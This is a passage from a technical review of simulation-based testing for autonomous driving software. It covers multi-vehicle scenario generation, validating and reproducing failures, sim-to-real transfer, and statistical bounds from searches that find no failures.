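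Huai, Chen and colleagues had already built a tool around this idea, DoppelTest, in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. Every car runs its own copy of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Each copy receives the exact positions of the other cars, so the tests exclude camera and radar errors. A genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best scenarios so far, chooses the cars' routes and starting times, the pedestrians and the timing of the traffic lights. It has four objectives: bring road users close together, make the cars take many different decisions, make routes cross and cause violations.

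The copies also make it easier to assign fault. Huai and colleagues argue that if Apollo is driving every car, a collision between cars must be Apollo's fault. For comparison, they tested one Apollo car among vehicles that moved at constant speed and did not react to other traffic. In 240 hours, this produced 1,109 collisions. The other vehicle was at fault in all of them, and in 1,097 it hit the Apollo car from behind. In the same amount of time, DoppelTest found 123 violations for which Apollo was responsible.

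The comparison clearly shows that a raw count of collisions means little. It is less informative about the value of using copies, because DoppelTest also had a guided search and the baseline did not, and because traffic that never brakes is about the weakest alternative to copies.

Many of the 123 violations were not interaction failures. Huai and colleagues sorted the violations into eight types by cause. Five types cover the 83 collisions. The other 40 violations are 33 rolling stops at stop signs, five red-light violations and two failures to plan a route, all of which a car could commit on an empty road. Some of the 83 collisions may also come from a weakness in one car. The most common type, with 41 cases, is a failure to react in time when another road user suddenly changes direction.

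One collision does show a chain of reactions. Car A has stopped in its lane. Car B moves into the oncoming lane to pass it, detects car C approaching and stops on the centre line to give way. Car C tries to go around B through the other lane, but A is in the way, so C stops too. With C stopped, B returns to its own lane without allowing for A, which is now moving at 10 m/s, and the two collide. B's last move was plainly an error, but it led to a collision only because of how the other two cars had reacted.

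### Counting changed plans

Cavaleri and colleagues' tool, EVITA, also fills the road with copies, but it rewards the search for interactions instead of violations. It records an interaction when two conditions hold:

1. A car has changed its planned path since the previous time step.
2. Something in the scene, such as another car, a traffic light or a road sign, probably caused the change.

Apollo reports both facts in its internal messages. FrenetiX, the other driving system in the study, calculates a new plan in every control cycle whether or not anything has happened, so EVITA has to compare the old plan with the new one. It adds up the distances between the two planned positions at each future moment that both plans cover:

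ED = Σ ‖old position − new position‖.

If the positions differ by 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 metres at five future moments, ED is their sum, 3 metres. The plan counts as changed if ED exceeds a set threshold. For the second condition, EVITA checks whether another vehicle is nearby. This check sometimes attributes a routine change to a car that did not cause it, though Cavaleri and colleagues found few such errors in a sample.

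EVITA then places each interaction on an interaction map. It measures how far the planned position has moved forwards or backwards and left or right at the last moment both plans cover. The map is a grid with ten ranges in each direction, plus one for larger changes. A car that decides to slow down and keep right fills a cell towards the back and right. The number of filled cells measures coverage, because each cell counts as one type of interaction.

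A full map is weaker evidence than it sounds because it records how one car changed its plan, but not whether the other car responded. In the Apollo tests, stopping for a red light also counts as an interaction.

The search has three objectives:

- as many interactions as possible, added up over all cars and time steps
- interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios
- as few cars as possible.

For the second objective, EVITA counts the interactions in each of eight directions and measures the distance to the most similar earlier scenario. This can score a scenario with more interactions in the same direction higher than one with interactions in a new direction. Suppose an earlier scenario had ten changes of plan to the left. A new one with 40 to the left is at a distance of 30, while one with ten to the right is at a distance of only 14. Comparing the proportions in each direction would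 avoid this problem.

### More interactions and more kinds of failure

EVITA has no objective based on collisions, so its results help test whether searching for interactions also finds failures. Cavaleri and colleagues ran EVITA and DoppelTest on FrenetiX, ten times on each of five road layouts. EVITA produced more interactions and more types of collision on all five. They conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions.

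The Apollo results fit that conclusion less well. The two tools produced similar numbers of interactions, and DoppelTest covered slightly more interaction types. Yet over repeated runs, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest produced 30 of 4 types. Something other than the variety of interactions must explain the difference.

The larger number of collisions can't fully explain the difference in types either. In a random sample of 30 of EVITA's 53 collisions, each type would have at least a 30 in 53 chance of appearing. The sample would contain at least about eight types on average, twice as many as DoppelTest found.

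The more serious problem is how collision types are defined. Cavaleri and colleagues classify a collision by the point of impact, the relative speed and the relative angle, which gives 968 possible types. These types describe how the cars hit each other but don't identify the cause. A single planning fault could cause a bump on the front left corner at 10 km/h and one in the middle of the front at 20 km/h, and these would count as two types. They also report that the collisions correspond to failed overtaking, so the 14 types may come from only a few faults. The eight types in the original DoppelTest study are different causes, so the two counts are not comparable.

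*BehAVExplor* (2023) gives some support for rewarding variety. Its search, which favours new behaviour by the tested car, found every distinct violation that its baselines found and some that they missed. But FITEST's results show that a search can use every rule for handling conflicts and still miss most of the failures. Searching for varied interactions is probably worthwhile, but the number of interaction types is a poor guide to how many faults a search has found. A better experiment would switch off EVITA's objectives one at a time and sort the resulting failures by cause.

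### Scripted, adversarial and reacting vehicles

Scripted vehicles are enough to expose some failures that involve several vehicles. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) describes a tool that replays each failing scene with the other road users removed one by one, to find which ones are necessary for the failure. In one case, two cars cross an intersection one behind the other. Apollo treats them as having the same speed and misjudges the second car's acceleration. The failure occurs only when both cars are present, but neither has to react to Apollo.

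Simulating several vehicles that run copies of the same driving software and react to one another can reveal failures that occur even though every vehicle is programmed to avoid accidents. But the copies behave like the car under test, so if the software never cuts in sharply, they can't test how it handles a sharp cut-in. They may also avoid collisions only because they follow the same unwritten conventions, such as how long to wait before moving off. DoppelTest and EVITA have so far used copies of one driving system at a time, so their results don't show how vehicles running different companies' software interact.

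An adversary can behave in ways the tested software never would, but many of the crashes it causes may be unavoidable. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, address this with an adversarial car whose aggression engineers can adjust. Its reward at each step is

sin(α) · disruption + cos(α) · own progress + penalties and a collision term,

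where α runs from 0 to π/2. Near 0, the adversary mainly tries to make progress. Near π/2, it mainly tries to slow or block the car under test. The table shows how often three driving programs collided at five intensities, given as a share of the maximum α:

| Intensity | Rule-based | Neural network | Neural network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 50% | 28% | 44% | 32% |
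| 70% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

At the top two intensities, almost every run ends in a collision, so the results can't distinguish a good driver from a bad one. The low intensities are much more informative, because the network with memory crashes in about a quarter of runs or more even when the other car does little to interfere. Engineers should look at those crashes first.

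The steep rise in the middle is partly an effect of the reward. The adversary loses a point for a collision at intensities up to 30% and gains a point above that. So somewhere between 30% and 50% it starts trying to crash, rather than just becoming gradually more aggressive.

Collision rates also hide a different kind of failure. At 30% intensity, the network without memory never collided, but it completed its task in only 46% of runs. *BehAVExplor* reports deadlocks in which Apollo and other vehicles move into the same area and block each other. A requirement that only sets a minimum distance would give a high score to cars that stand still forever. Engineers can catch this with a second requirement, such as

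F[0,120] (distance to destination ≤ 5),

which gives the car 120 seconds to get within 5 metres of its destination.

### How fast the combinations grow

EVITA describes each car by a starting position, a starting speed and a destination. With five options for each, one car has 125 possible set-ups, and every further car multiplies the total by 125:

| Cars | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Possible set-ups |
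|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 15,625 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | about 2 million |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8 | 28 | 247 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ |

EVITA takes about half a minute per scenario on FrenetiX. At that rate, trying every scenario would take about five days for two cars and nearly two years for three. Swapping two identical copies doesn't change the scenario, so the number of distinct scenarios is smaller, but for eight cars it is still more than a trillion.

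Adversaries make the growth much worse because the search controls them throughout the run. Guo and colleagues' adversary has three possible actions at every step. Over 40 steps, that allows about 10¹⁹ sequences for one adversary and 10³⁸ for two. Testing with one adversary among several reacting cars is therefore more practical than testing with many adversaries.

Many failures need only a few cars. Huai and colleagues report that two copies of Apollo are enough to produce all eight of their failure types, in some cases with pedestrians and traffic signals. On FrenetiX, most of EVITA's scenarios had two to four cars, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight. But on two of the road layouts, both tools generated many scenarios with seven or eight cars.

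It makes sense to start with two cars and add more only when new runs stop producing new causes of failure. But finding that every pair is safe isn't enough reason to stop at two. In the five-car line, every follower would be safe directly behind the lead car, and the failure appears only when all five drive together. Splitting a scene into pairs saves computation, but it would miss this failure, as well as a conflict that needs three aircraft.

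## Checking, sorting and reproducing the failures found

A long search can return more failing runs than anyone has time to read, and many of them don't help engineers improve the system under test, like the collisions that non-reacting traffic caused in the Apollo tests. Before engineers change the system, they have to check whether the run violates the requirement, whether a better controller could have avoided the failure, and whether it would happen outside this particular simulator.

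### Replaying the run and checking the verdict

The easiest check is to save the failing input, run it again from the file and score it with software other than the search tool. The yearly falsification competition has done this since 2021. Each team submits the input signals for every run, the verdict it expects and, if available, the robustness. Khandait and colleagues then check that the input stays within the permitted ranges, that the verdict is correct and that the robustness agrees with the verdict.

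In 2026 the validator rejected some counterexamples for reasons unrelated to the search. One fuel-control requirement applies only while the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs stayed just under that limit, but exporting them to a text file rounded them to exactly 61.2, which is not allowed. Both the tool and the validator gave correct results for the values they used. The competition limits precision to keep its files small, but an engineering team can store the full values.

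The validator rejected some of FalCAuN's results because the two tools interpret formulas differently. FalCAuN evaluates formulas at separate moments, five seconds apart for the chasing cars. Suppose the gap between the last two cars must reach 15 at some point in every 30 seconds. If the readings peak at 14.9 but the gap reaches 15.2 between two of them, a tool that relies on the readings reports a false violation. FalCAuN can also use the highest and lowest values between readings, but this removes the discrepancy only for formulas that don't nest one time operator inside another. The validator did not confirm FalCAuN's results for CC4, which has three nested time operators.

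Part-X, another search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, reported violations in all ten runs for each of two fuel-control requirements, and the validator confirmed none of the twenty. Khandait and colleagues don't analyse these results, and they plan to check the validator for bugs too. When a tool and a validator disagree, a plot of the signals around the critical time will often show which is right.

### Could a better controller have avoided it?

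Adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely disturbances but can still return useless failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that it tends to return collisions the car could not have avoided, and to return the same type repeatedly. They used the pedestrian crossing from the earlier experiments and added one term to the reward to address each problem.

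The term for unavoidable collisions uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules. The rules define a safe distance from the speeds and braking limits of both parties, and they prescribe how each must respond once the distance is too short. A time step counts as improper if the car doesn't respond as prescribed. With the new term, a collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold. The search is also meant to favour runs with a larger share, on the assumption that they are closer to a collision of the right kind. (The printed formula subtracts the share from the reward, which would steer the search away from such runs, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

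Corso and colleagues trained one adversary with each reward and drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each adversary. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In a typical example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision run, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it, a weakness that engineers can work on.

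As in the two-lane highway study, whether the car is at fault depends on the assumed reaction time, which Corso and colleagues set to zero because their simulated car had no delay. At 11.1 m/s, a car needs 9 metres to stop at their braking limit of 0.7 g, so it is at fault if it hits a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. With a reaction time of one second, it travels 11 metres before it has to brake and can hit the pedestrian without acting improperly at any step.

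Blame also differs from avoidability, since a car may obey every rule and still have had room to swerve. Engineers can test avoidability more directly by replaying the disturbances with an idealised controller that brakes fully as soon as the hazard becomes visible. If that controller avoids the crash, the failure was avoidable. If it crashes too, they can try steering before setting the run aside.

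### Twenty-five copies of one failure

The second experiment placed two cars and two pedestrians at the crossing and used tree search to collect 25 failures. To discourage repeats, Corso and colleagues gave each new failure a bonus for being unlike the best ones already found. They cut each path into n segments, took the centre c of each segment and averaged the distances between matching centres:

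D = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖.

The bonus is proportional to the average D between the new failure and the earlier ones.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, all 25 failures were the same useless case, a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped. With the bonus, ten pointed to possible weaknesses in the driving policy, and six of those involved both cars. The other 15 were still caused by the pedestrian, because the study tested the two reward terms separately. However, because the bonus rewards novelty, the run with the highest reward may no longer be the most likely failure.

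Two different paths can also have the same cause, so the results still need sorting. To cluster failing runs, engineers describe each one by a list of numbers, called features, and group runs whose numbers are close together. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses features such as the smallest distance to another road user, the speed at that moment and the hardest braking. HDBSCAN, its clustering algorithm, finds dense groups and leaves isolated runs ungrouped. Each group needed at least three runs for one driving system and six for the other, so a failure that occurred only once could not form a group. Engineers should read the ungrouped runs individually, because a rare interaction failure may be among them. They should also rescale the features before clustering, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distances, much as engine speed dominates robustness.

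A group of failures becomes useful when someone can describe what its members have in common. Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, sorted collisions into five types: those with an object, those with a pedestrian, and those with another vehicle from the front, side or rear. They then tried to predict which encounters between vehicles would lead to failure from three readable features: time to collision, distance and relative speed. The predictions caught most failures in all but one scenario, but 59% to 88% of the encounters flagged were harmless (a precision of 0.12 to 0.41).

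Their description of Apollo's failures is far more useful because it gives a mechanism. When another vehicle moves into Apollo's lane, the planner produces a sharp avoiding path. The controller then steers from side to side, the swings can grow, and the car leaves its lane and hits a pole or a wall. Of the 30 new failures found in Apollo, 21 were collisions with objects. An engineer can test this explanation by smoothing the planned path or retuning the controller, then replaying the whole group of failures. If most of the crashes disappear, they probably had one cause. They may also be interaction failures, if the planner and the controller each meet their own specification.

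### When the same input gives different results

Many simulators are flaky, meaning that the same input can pass in one run and fail in the next. The causes include graphics rendering, the order in which parallel tasks finish and delays in messages between programs. Reported rates differ enormously:

- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) gives 1% to 5% of tests, depending on how it defines a failure.
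- *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, were potentially flaky.
- Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, cite rates of up to 74% in some set-ups.

With a range this wide, a team has to measure its own rate, for example by running 50 tests ten times each. It should also log what the simulator actually did. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it created, so a replay may contain different traffic.

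Searching makes flakiness worse, because keeping the lowest of 1,500 scores favours runs in which chance lowered the score. But one clean replay is no reason to discard a failure. If a failure occurs in 30% of replays, the chance of not seeing it is 70% with one replay but only 3% with ten.

How to handle an intermittent failure depends on the source of the randomness. Valle and colleagues studied an industrial lift system whose simulator is repeatable but whose dispatching software makes random choices. If that software fails in one replay out of five, passengers can expect the same failure about one time in five under the same traffic. They also studied a small rover whose variation comes mainly from the simulator and the message system. A real rover's timing also varies, but the amount may be quite different, so the simulated failure rate is weak evidence of the real one.

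Shrinking the test helps in both cases. Delta debugging removes part of a failing input, runs the test again and keeps the shorter version if the failure still occurs. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. The standard method runs each candidate only once, which doesn't work if the outcome varies between runs. Valle and colleagues run the original test repeatedly, group its failures and accept a shorter test only if its failures statistically match one of those groups. A faster version provisionally accepts candidates after a single run and does the repeated runs only when needed.

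The shortened tests were more repeatable than the originals. Tests from the faster version reproduced the failure at a median rate of 100% on two of the rover's circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing parts of the run that add random variation without contributing to the failure. Some improvement is to be expected, though, because the method rejects shortened tests that do not reproduce the failure.

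The same idea can simplify the failures that adaptive stress testing finds. In the truck study, one could reset each disturbance to its most likely value and keep the change if the truck still crashed. This would remove the adversary's unnecessary push to the right and leave a more likely failure.

### Two simulators that disagree

A failure can recur on every replay and still be an artefact of the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't occur in reality, from false confidence, which arises when a simulator misses real failures. They reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, of which only 61 measured more than one kind, such as both sensor readings and vehicle motion. Even these studies don't necessarily show which differences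 change whether a test passes or fails.

Repeating a test in another simulator can catch false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes an approach called digital siblings, in which agreement between two simulators increases confidence in a result. Agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the simulators differ. If both give the car perfect knowledge of its surroundings, they can agree on a result that would change with a real sensor.

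Running everything twice is expensive, so Sorokin and colleagues try to predict when the second simulator is necessary. Their tool, SimFusion, works with a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one:

1. It runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether the verdicts agree.
2. It trains a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
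3. During the search, it uses the fast simulator when the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and the detailed simulator otherwise.
4. It reruns failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one and counts only those that recur.

The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for the other, FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. According to the paper's text, the fast simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply the opposite. Either way, at most about a quarter of the failures found in the fast simulator recurred in the detailed one.

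The table gives the mean number of confirmed failures per search. All three methods had the same time budget in each scenario.

| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses (Autoware Mini) | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cuts in (Autoware Mini) | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the 99 seconds for the surrogate model.

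Most of these gains came from mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier. In their own comparison, the classifier improved on choosing a simulator at random by only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, this implies about 36 failures per search with random choice, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion. A team without the time to train a classifier could start with random choice and get much of the benefit.

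Using the fast simulator saves time but misses some failures. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in it, 20% of the pedestrian cases and 16% of the FrenetiX cases failed in the detailed simulator. A failure counts as "confirmed" here if it recurred in the detailed simulator, which does not establish that it would happen on a real road.

### From the simulator to the track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a track with a real car running Apollo. They built a detailed digital copy of the track and simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The search varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the pause. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and 2% of the 1,294 simulated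 tests violated this requirement.

The team chose seven tests and ran each several times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Runs that violated the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five violations was a collision with the dummy. If the runs were independent, a contrast this strong between simulated failures and simulated passes would arise by chance alone less than 1% of the time, so the simulator clearly helped to pick dangerous tests. The proportion of simulated failures that transferred is much less certain. With only eight runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

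A test can fail in simulation and on the track for different reasons. In one run of the first failing test, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second and hit the dummy. In another run of the same test, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and going ahead. Four of the six unsafe track runs involved this switching, including the one from a test that had passed in simulation. To confirm a particular defect, engineers have to compare the logs from the simulator and the car, not just the pass/fail results.

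The distances also varied widely. One test with a simulated minimum distance of 4.8 metres produced minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track. Part of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand after a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four runs using their actual timings, five times each. The greatest deviation between the real and simulated paths, in metres or seconds, still averaged 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

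The repeated simulations differed even though the simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues suggest that tests that vary little across repeated simulations are more likely to transfer to the track. This is a useful way to choose which tests to run there, because eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

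*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (November 2026) uses simulation to find where a real car can attempt a J-turn, a fast reversing spin, at the lowest risk. The real car reached 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation. Measures of the path's shape transferred directly to the real car, while turning rates transferred only after adjustment for speed. The simulated body barely rolled under sharp sideways acceleration, which suggests that the simulated suspension is too stiff. The study shows how to decide which simulated measurements to trust, but because it looked for safe places to test, it doesn't show how often simulated failures transfer. Neither track study included a second moving vehicle, so neither shows how well failures between vehicles carry over from simulation.

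### Symptoms, causes and remedies

A failure that passes these checks is worth fixing. Its shortened input then becomes a permanent test, rerun after every change to the system.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The checker rejects the input as out of range | Rounding during export | Store full-precision values or the random seed |
| The input is valid, but tool and checker disagree on the verdict | The tool ignores behaviour between readings | Read the signals more often and plot them around the critical time |
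| The failure disappears on replay | Randomness in the simulator or the system under test | Replay at least ten times, log what the simulator created and shrink the input |
| An idealised controller fails too | The disturbances force the failure | Narrow their ranges or reward only failures for which the system is responsible |
| Nearly all failures look alike | The search keeps returning to one weakness | Add a dissimilarity bonus, or fix the weakness and search again |
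| A fix removes only part of a group | The group contains several causes | Add features that describe the system's decisions and regroup |
| The failure occurs in only one simulator | Simplified physics or sensing | Compare the signals where the runs diverge, then measure the real system |
| Track runs of one test differ widely | Imprecise equipment or an overly sensitive system | Record the actual timings and simulate them several times |
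| The car fails on the track for a different reason | The match in outcome is a coincidence | Treat it as a new failure and keep the simulated one unconfirmed |

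## Judging a search that finds nothing

When a search ends without a counterexample, engineers must judge what the passing runs imply about the inputs they did not try. That depends mostly on how the search chose its inputs, and random testing is the simplest case.

### What random tests establish

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all inputs, and every test draws a new input independently. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

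p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

After 1,500 passing runs, the bound is about 0.002, or one input in 500. If the true failure probability were higher, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would pass every run. Smaller failure probabilities remain possible, since a system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 22% chance of passing all 1,500.

The bound shrinks slowly. At one second per run, a bound of one in a million takes three million clean runs, or five weeks, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion, or 95 years.

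A correct bound on the failure rate does not rule out a failure. All 15,000 randomly sampled AT1 simulations passed, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.02% of inputs sampled this way break the speed limit, but full throttle does break it.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tests used. The competition's random baseline draws throttle values uniformly, unlike real drivers. If 1% of real trips include the long spell of full throttle that uniform sampling almost never produces, the car could break the limit on 1% of trips, 50 times the bound.

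A team that fixes a fault and reruns the same 1,500 inputs until they all pass has fitted the system to its tests, so it needs new inputs before it can use the formula. Checking many requirements on the same runs is much less of a problem. For 95% confidence in 20 requirements at once, the bound rises only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

### Why an optimiser's runs are different

The formula works because every random test has the same chance of hitting a failure. An optimiser's tests don't, because it chooses them near earlier tests that scored low. Suppose failures fill 1% of the input space, but scores get lower towards a different part of it. A search of 1,500 runs makes the first 50 at random and the other 1,450 in that part, where there are no failures. Its chance of missing the failures is 0.99^50, or 61%. Applying the formula as if all 1,500 runs were random would give about three in ten million.

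ForeSee searched CC2 ten times, with 1,500 runs per search, and found no failures. Treating one of these searches as 1,500 random tests would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the share of inputs that fail, but the results of random sampling suggest the true share is about 8%.

An optimiser's empty result can also be much stronger evidence than an empty result from random testing, as CRLFal's quick success on AT1 suggests. Engineers can check whether it is by planting faults in copies of the system and running the search on them. If the search finds all 30 of 30 planted faults, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 10% of similar faults. But planted faults may be easier to find than an interaction nobody has thought of.

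Repeating the search adds less evidence than one might expect. Ten searches that find nothing only show that the next one has at most a 26% chance of finding a failure, and all ten may miss the same kinds of failure.

The simplest remedy is to keep some random runs separate from the optimiser's runs. The Bayesian optimisation in Ψ-TaLiRo starts with 100 points sampled from the input space. If these are independent random draws and all pass, they support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, whatever the optimiser does afterwards.

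### Ten inputs, ten billion combinations

Ten inputs with ten levels each give ten billion combinations. A search of 1,500 runs tests at most about one in seven million of them.

The random-test bound is still 0.002, because the formula doesn't contain the number of inputs. What changes is how large a failure region can be, measured along each input, and still fall within the bound. The table shows the width of a cube-shaped region that fills 0.2% of the space:

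| Benchmark | Inputs | Width of the region along each input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ground collision avoidance | 3 | 13% of the range |
| Automatic transmission | 10 | 54% |
| Chasing cars | 40 | 86% |

With 40 inputs, a failure could occur across 86% of each input's range and still affect only one combination of input values in 500. If a failure needs each of ten inputs to be within a particular tenth of its range, it affects one combination in ten billion.

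Many failures depend on only a few inputs, which makes them much easier to find. If only three of the ten inputs matter, and each must fall within a particular tenth of its range, one random run in 1,000 fails on average. Random testing would have a 78% chance of finding such a failure in 1,500 runs. Engineers rarely know in advance how many inputs matter.

### How Part-X estimates the violating volume

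A statistical model can use the scores as well as the number of passes. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, use one to estimate how much of the input space violates the requirement. Their method starts with the whole space as one region and repeats these steps:

1. It simulates a set of spread-out inputs in the region, then uses Bayesian optimisation to add inputs that are likely to score low.
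2. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the kind that Bayesian optimisation uses, to the results.
3. It evaluates the model at thousands of random points. If the prediction minus 1.96 times the uncertainty stays above zero, it labels the region satisfying. If the prediction plus 1.96 times the uncertainty stays below zero, it labels the region violating.
4. If neither holds, it cuts the region in half along a randomly chosen input and treats each half as a new region, down to a minimum size.
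5. It continues to test labelled regions and withdraws a label if the updated model no longer supports it.

For example, if the lowest predicted score in a region is 6 with an uncertainty of 2, the lower limit is about 2.1 and Part-X classifies the region as satisfying. With an uncertainty of 4, the limit is −1.8, so Part-X splits the region. The violating volume is the share of the space where a chosen quantile of the model's prediction is below zero.

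On three mathematical test functions with two inputs each, this estimate was within 4% of the value from random sampling. Pedrielli and colleagues also tested the aircraft benchmark at several starting altitudes. They ran Part-X 50 times at each altitude, with 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with 250,000 random simulations. The table gives violating inputs per million:

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Part-X estimate | Upper limit | Random estimate |
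|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 687 | 702 | 679 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0 |

At a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found crashes that 250,000 random runs had missed. Its estimate for 2,338.5 feet is probably too conservative, because the lowest altitude found in each set of runs rises almost exactly in step with the starting altitude, which suggests that the crashes stop just above 2,338.4 feet. This is a good performance for a problem with three inputs and a smooth score.

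Pedrielli and colleagues calculate the upper limits from the 50 repeated runs, and the printed values match the average estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. The limits therefore show how much the estimate varies from run to run, which can be very different from how far it is from the truth. If every run estimates zero, the upper limit is also zero, even if the model is poor.

The paper also proves a bound on the volume that Part-X mislabels. The proof assumes that the score is smooth within each region, that the Gaussian process's settings are known in advance, and that its first runs pass a cross-validation check. For each region labelled satisfying, the guaranteed probability includes a factor 1 − δ, where

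δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n.

Here n is the number of runs in the region, α is the significance level and p is the model's probability of a violation. Suppose 2,000 runs are divided evenly among ten such regions. With α = 0.05, δ is at least 0.07 and the product of the ten factors is at most 47%, so the theorem can't support a claim of 95% confidence.

The paper's conclusion describes the violating volume as the probability that a falsifying input exists, but these are different quantities. At 2,338.4 feet, falsifying inputs certainly exist, but they make up about three in a million of the possible inputs.

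### Zeros in the competition table

Khandait and colleagues print Part-X's 95% limits for the 2026 competition benchmarks without analysing them in depth. The figures date back to Khandait (2022), in *Inside the Box*, a master's thesis. The thesis also gives results for random sampling with the same control points, so the two can be compared. These are some results for the constrained input format, with the share of failing inputs again estimated from random sampling's mean simulation count:

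| Requirement | Share of inputs that fail, from random sampling | Part-X's 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| AT51 | 4.9% | 22% to 59% |
| AT52 | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54 | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6b | 0.2% | 3.4% to 20% |
| CC1 | 6.1% | 28% to 89% |
| CCx | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |

For AT52, Part-X found a counterexample in all ten runs, after 66.5 simulations on average, but still reported an upper limit of zero. It did the same for CCx. Rounding is unlikely to explain the zeros, because the table uses scientific notation, which can show very small numbers.

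The other rows also cast doubt on Part-X's intervals. Random sampling falsified 13 of the transmission and chasing-car requirements in every run. For 11 of these, Part-X's whole interval lies above the random estimate, and only the interval for AT54 contains the estimate. The random estimates are rough, but most should be right to within a factor of about two, and many of the differences are far larger.

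The likely causes are the number of inputs and the shape of the scores. With ten or more inputs and only 2,000 simulations, the model is uncertain about most of the space, and uncertain inputs count as violating under a cautious quantile. AT52 concerns the gear, so its score jumps between fixed levels. A smooth model can fit a few negative scores as isolated dips that fill almost no volume. If this happens in every run, the spread between runs is zero and the interval shrinks to zero. This would explain the AT52 result, but the published figures don't confirm it.

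The result for SC with free inputs looks similar but may have another explanation. Part-X found no counterexample in ten runs and reported an upper limit of zero. Khandait and colleagues report that FReaK falsified SC in all ten runs in the 2025 competition. But in this format each team chooses its own control points. Part-X used 18, which may not be able to reproduce FReaK's counterexamples. If so, Part-X's estimate could be right for the inputs it searched.

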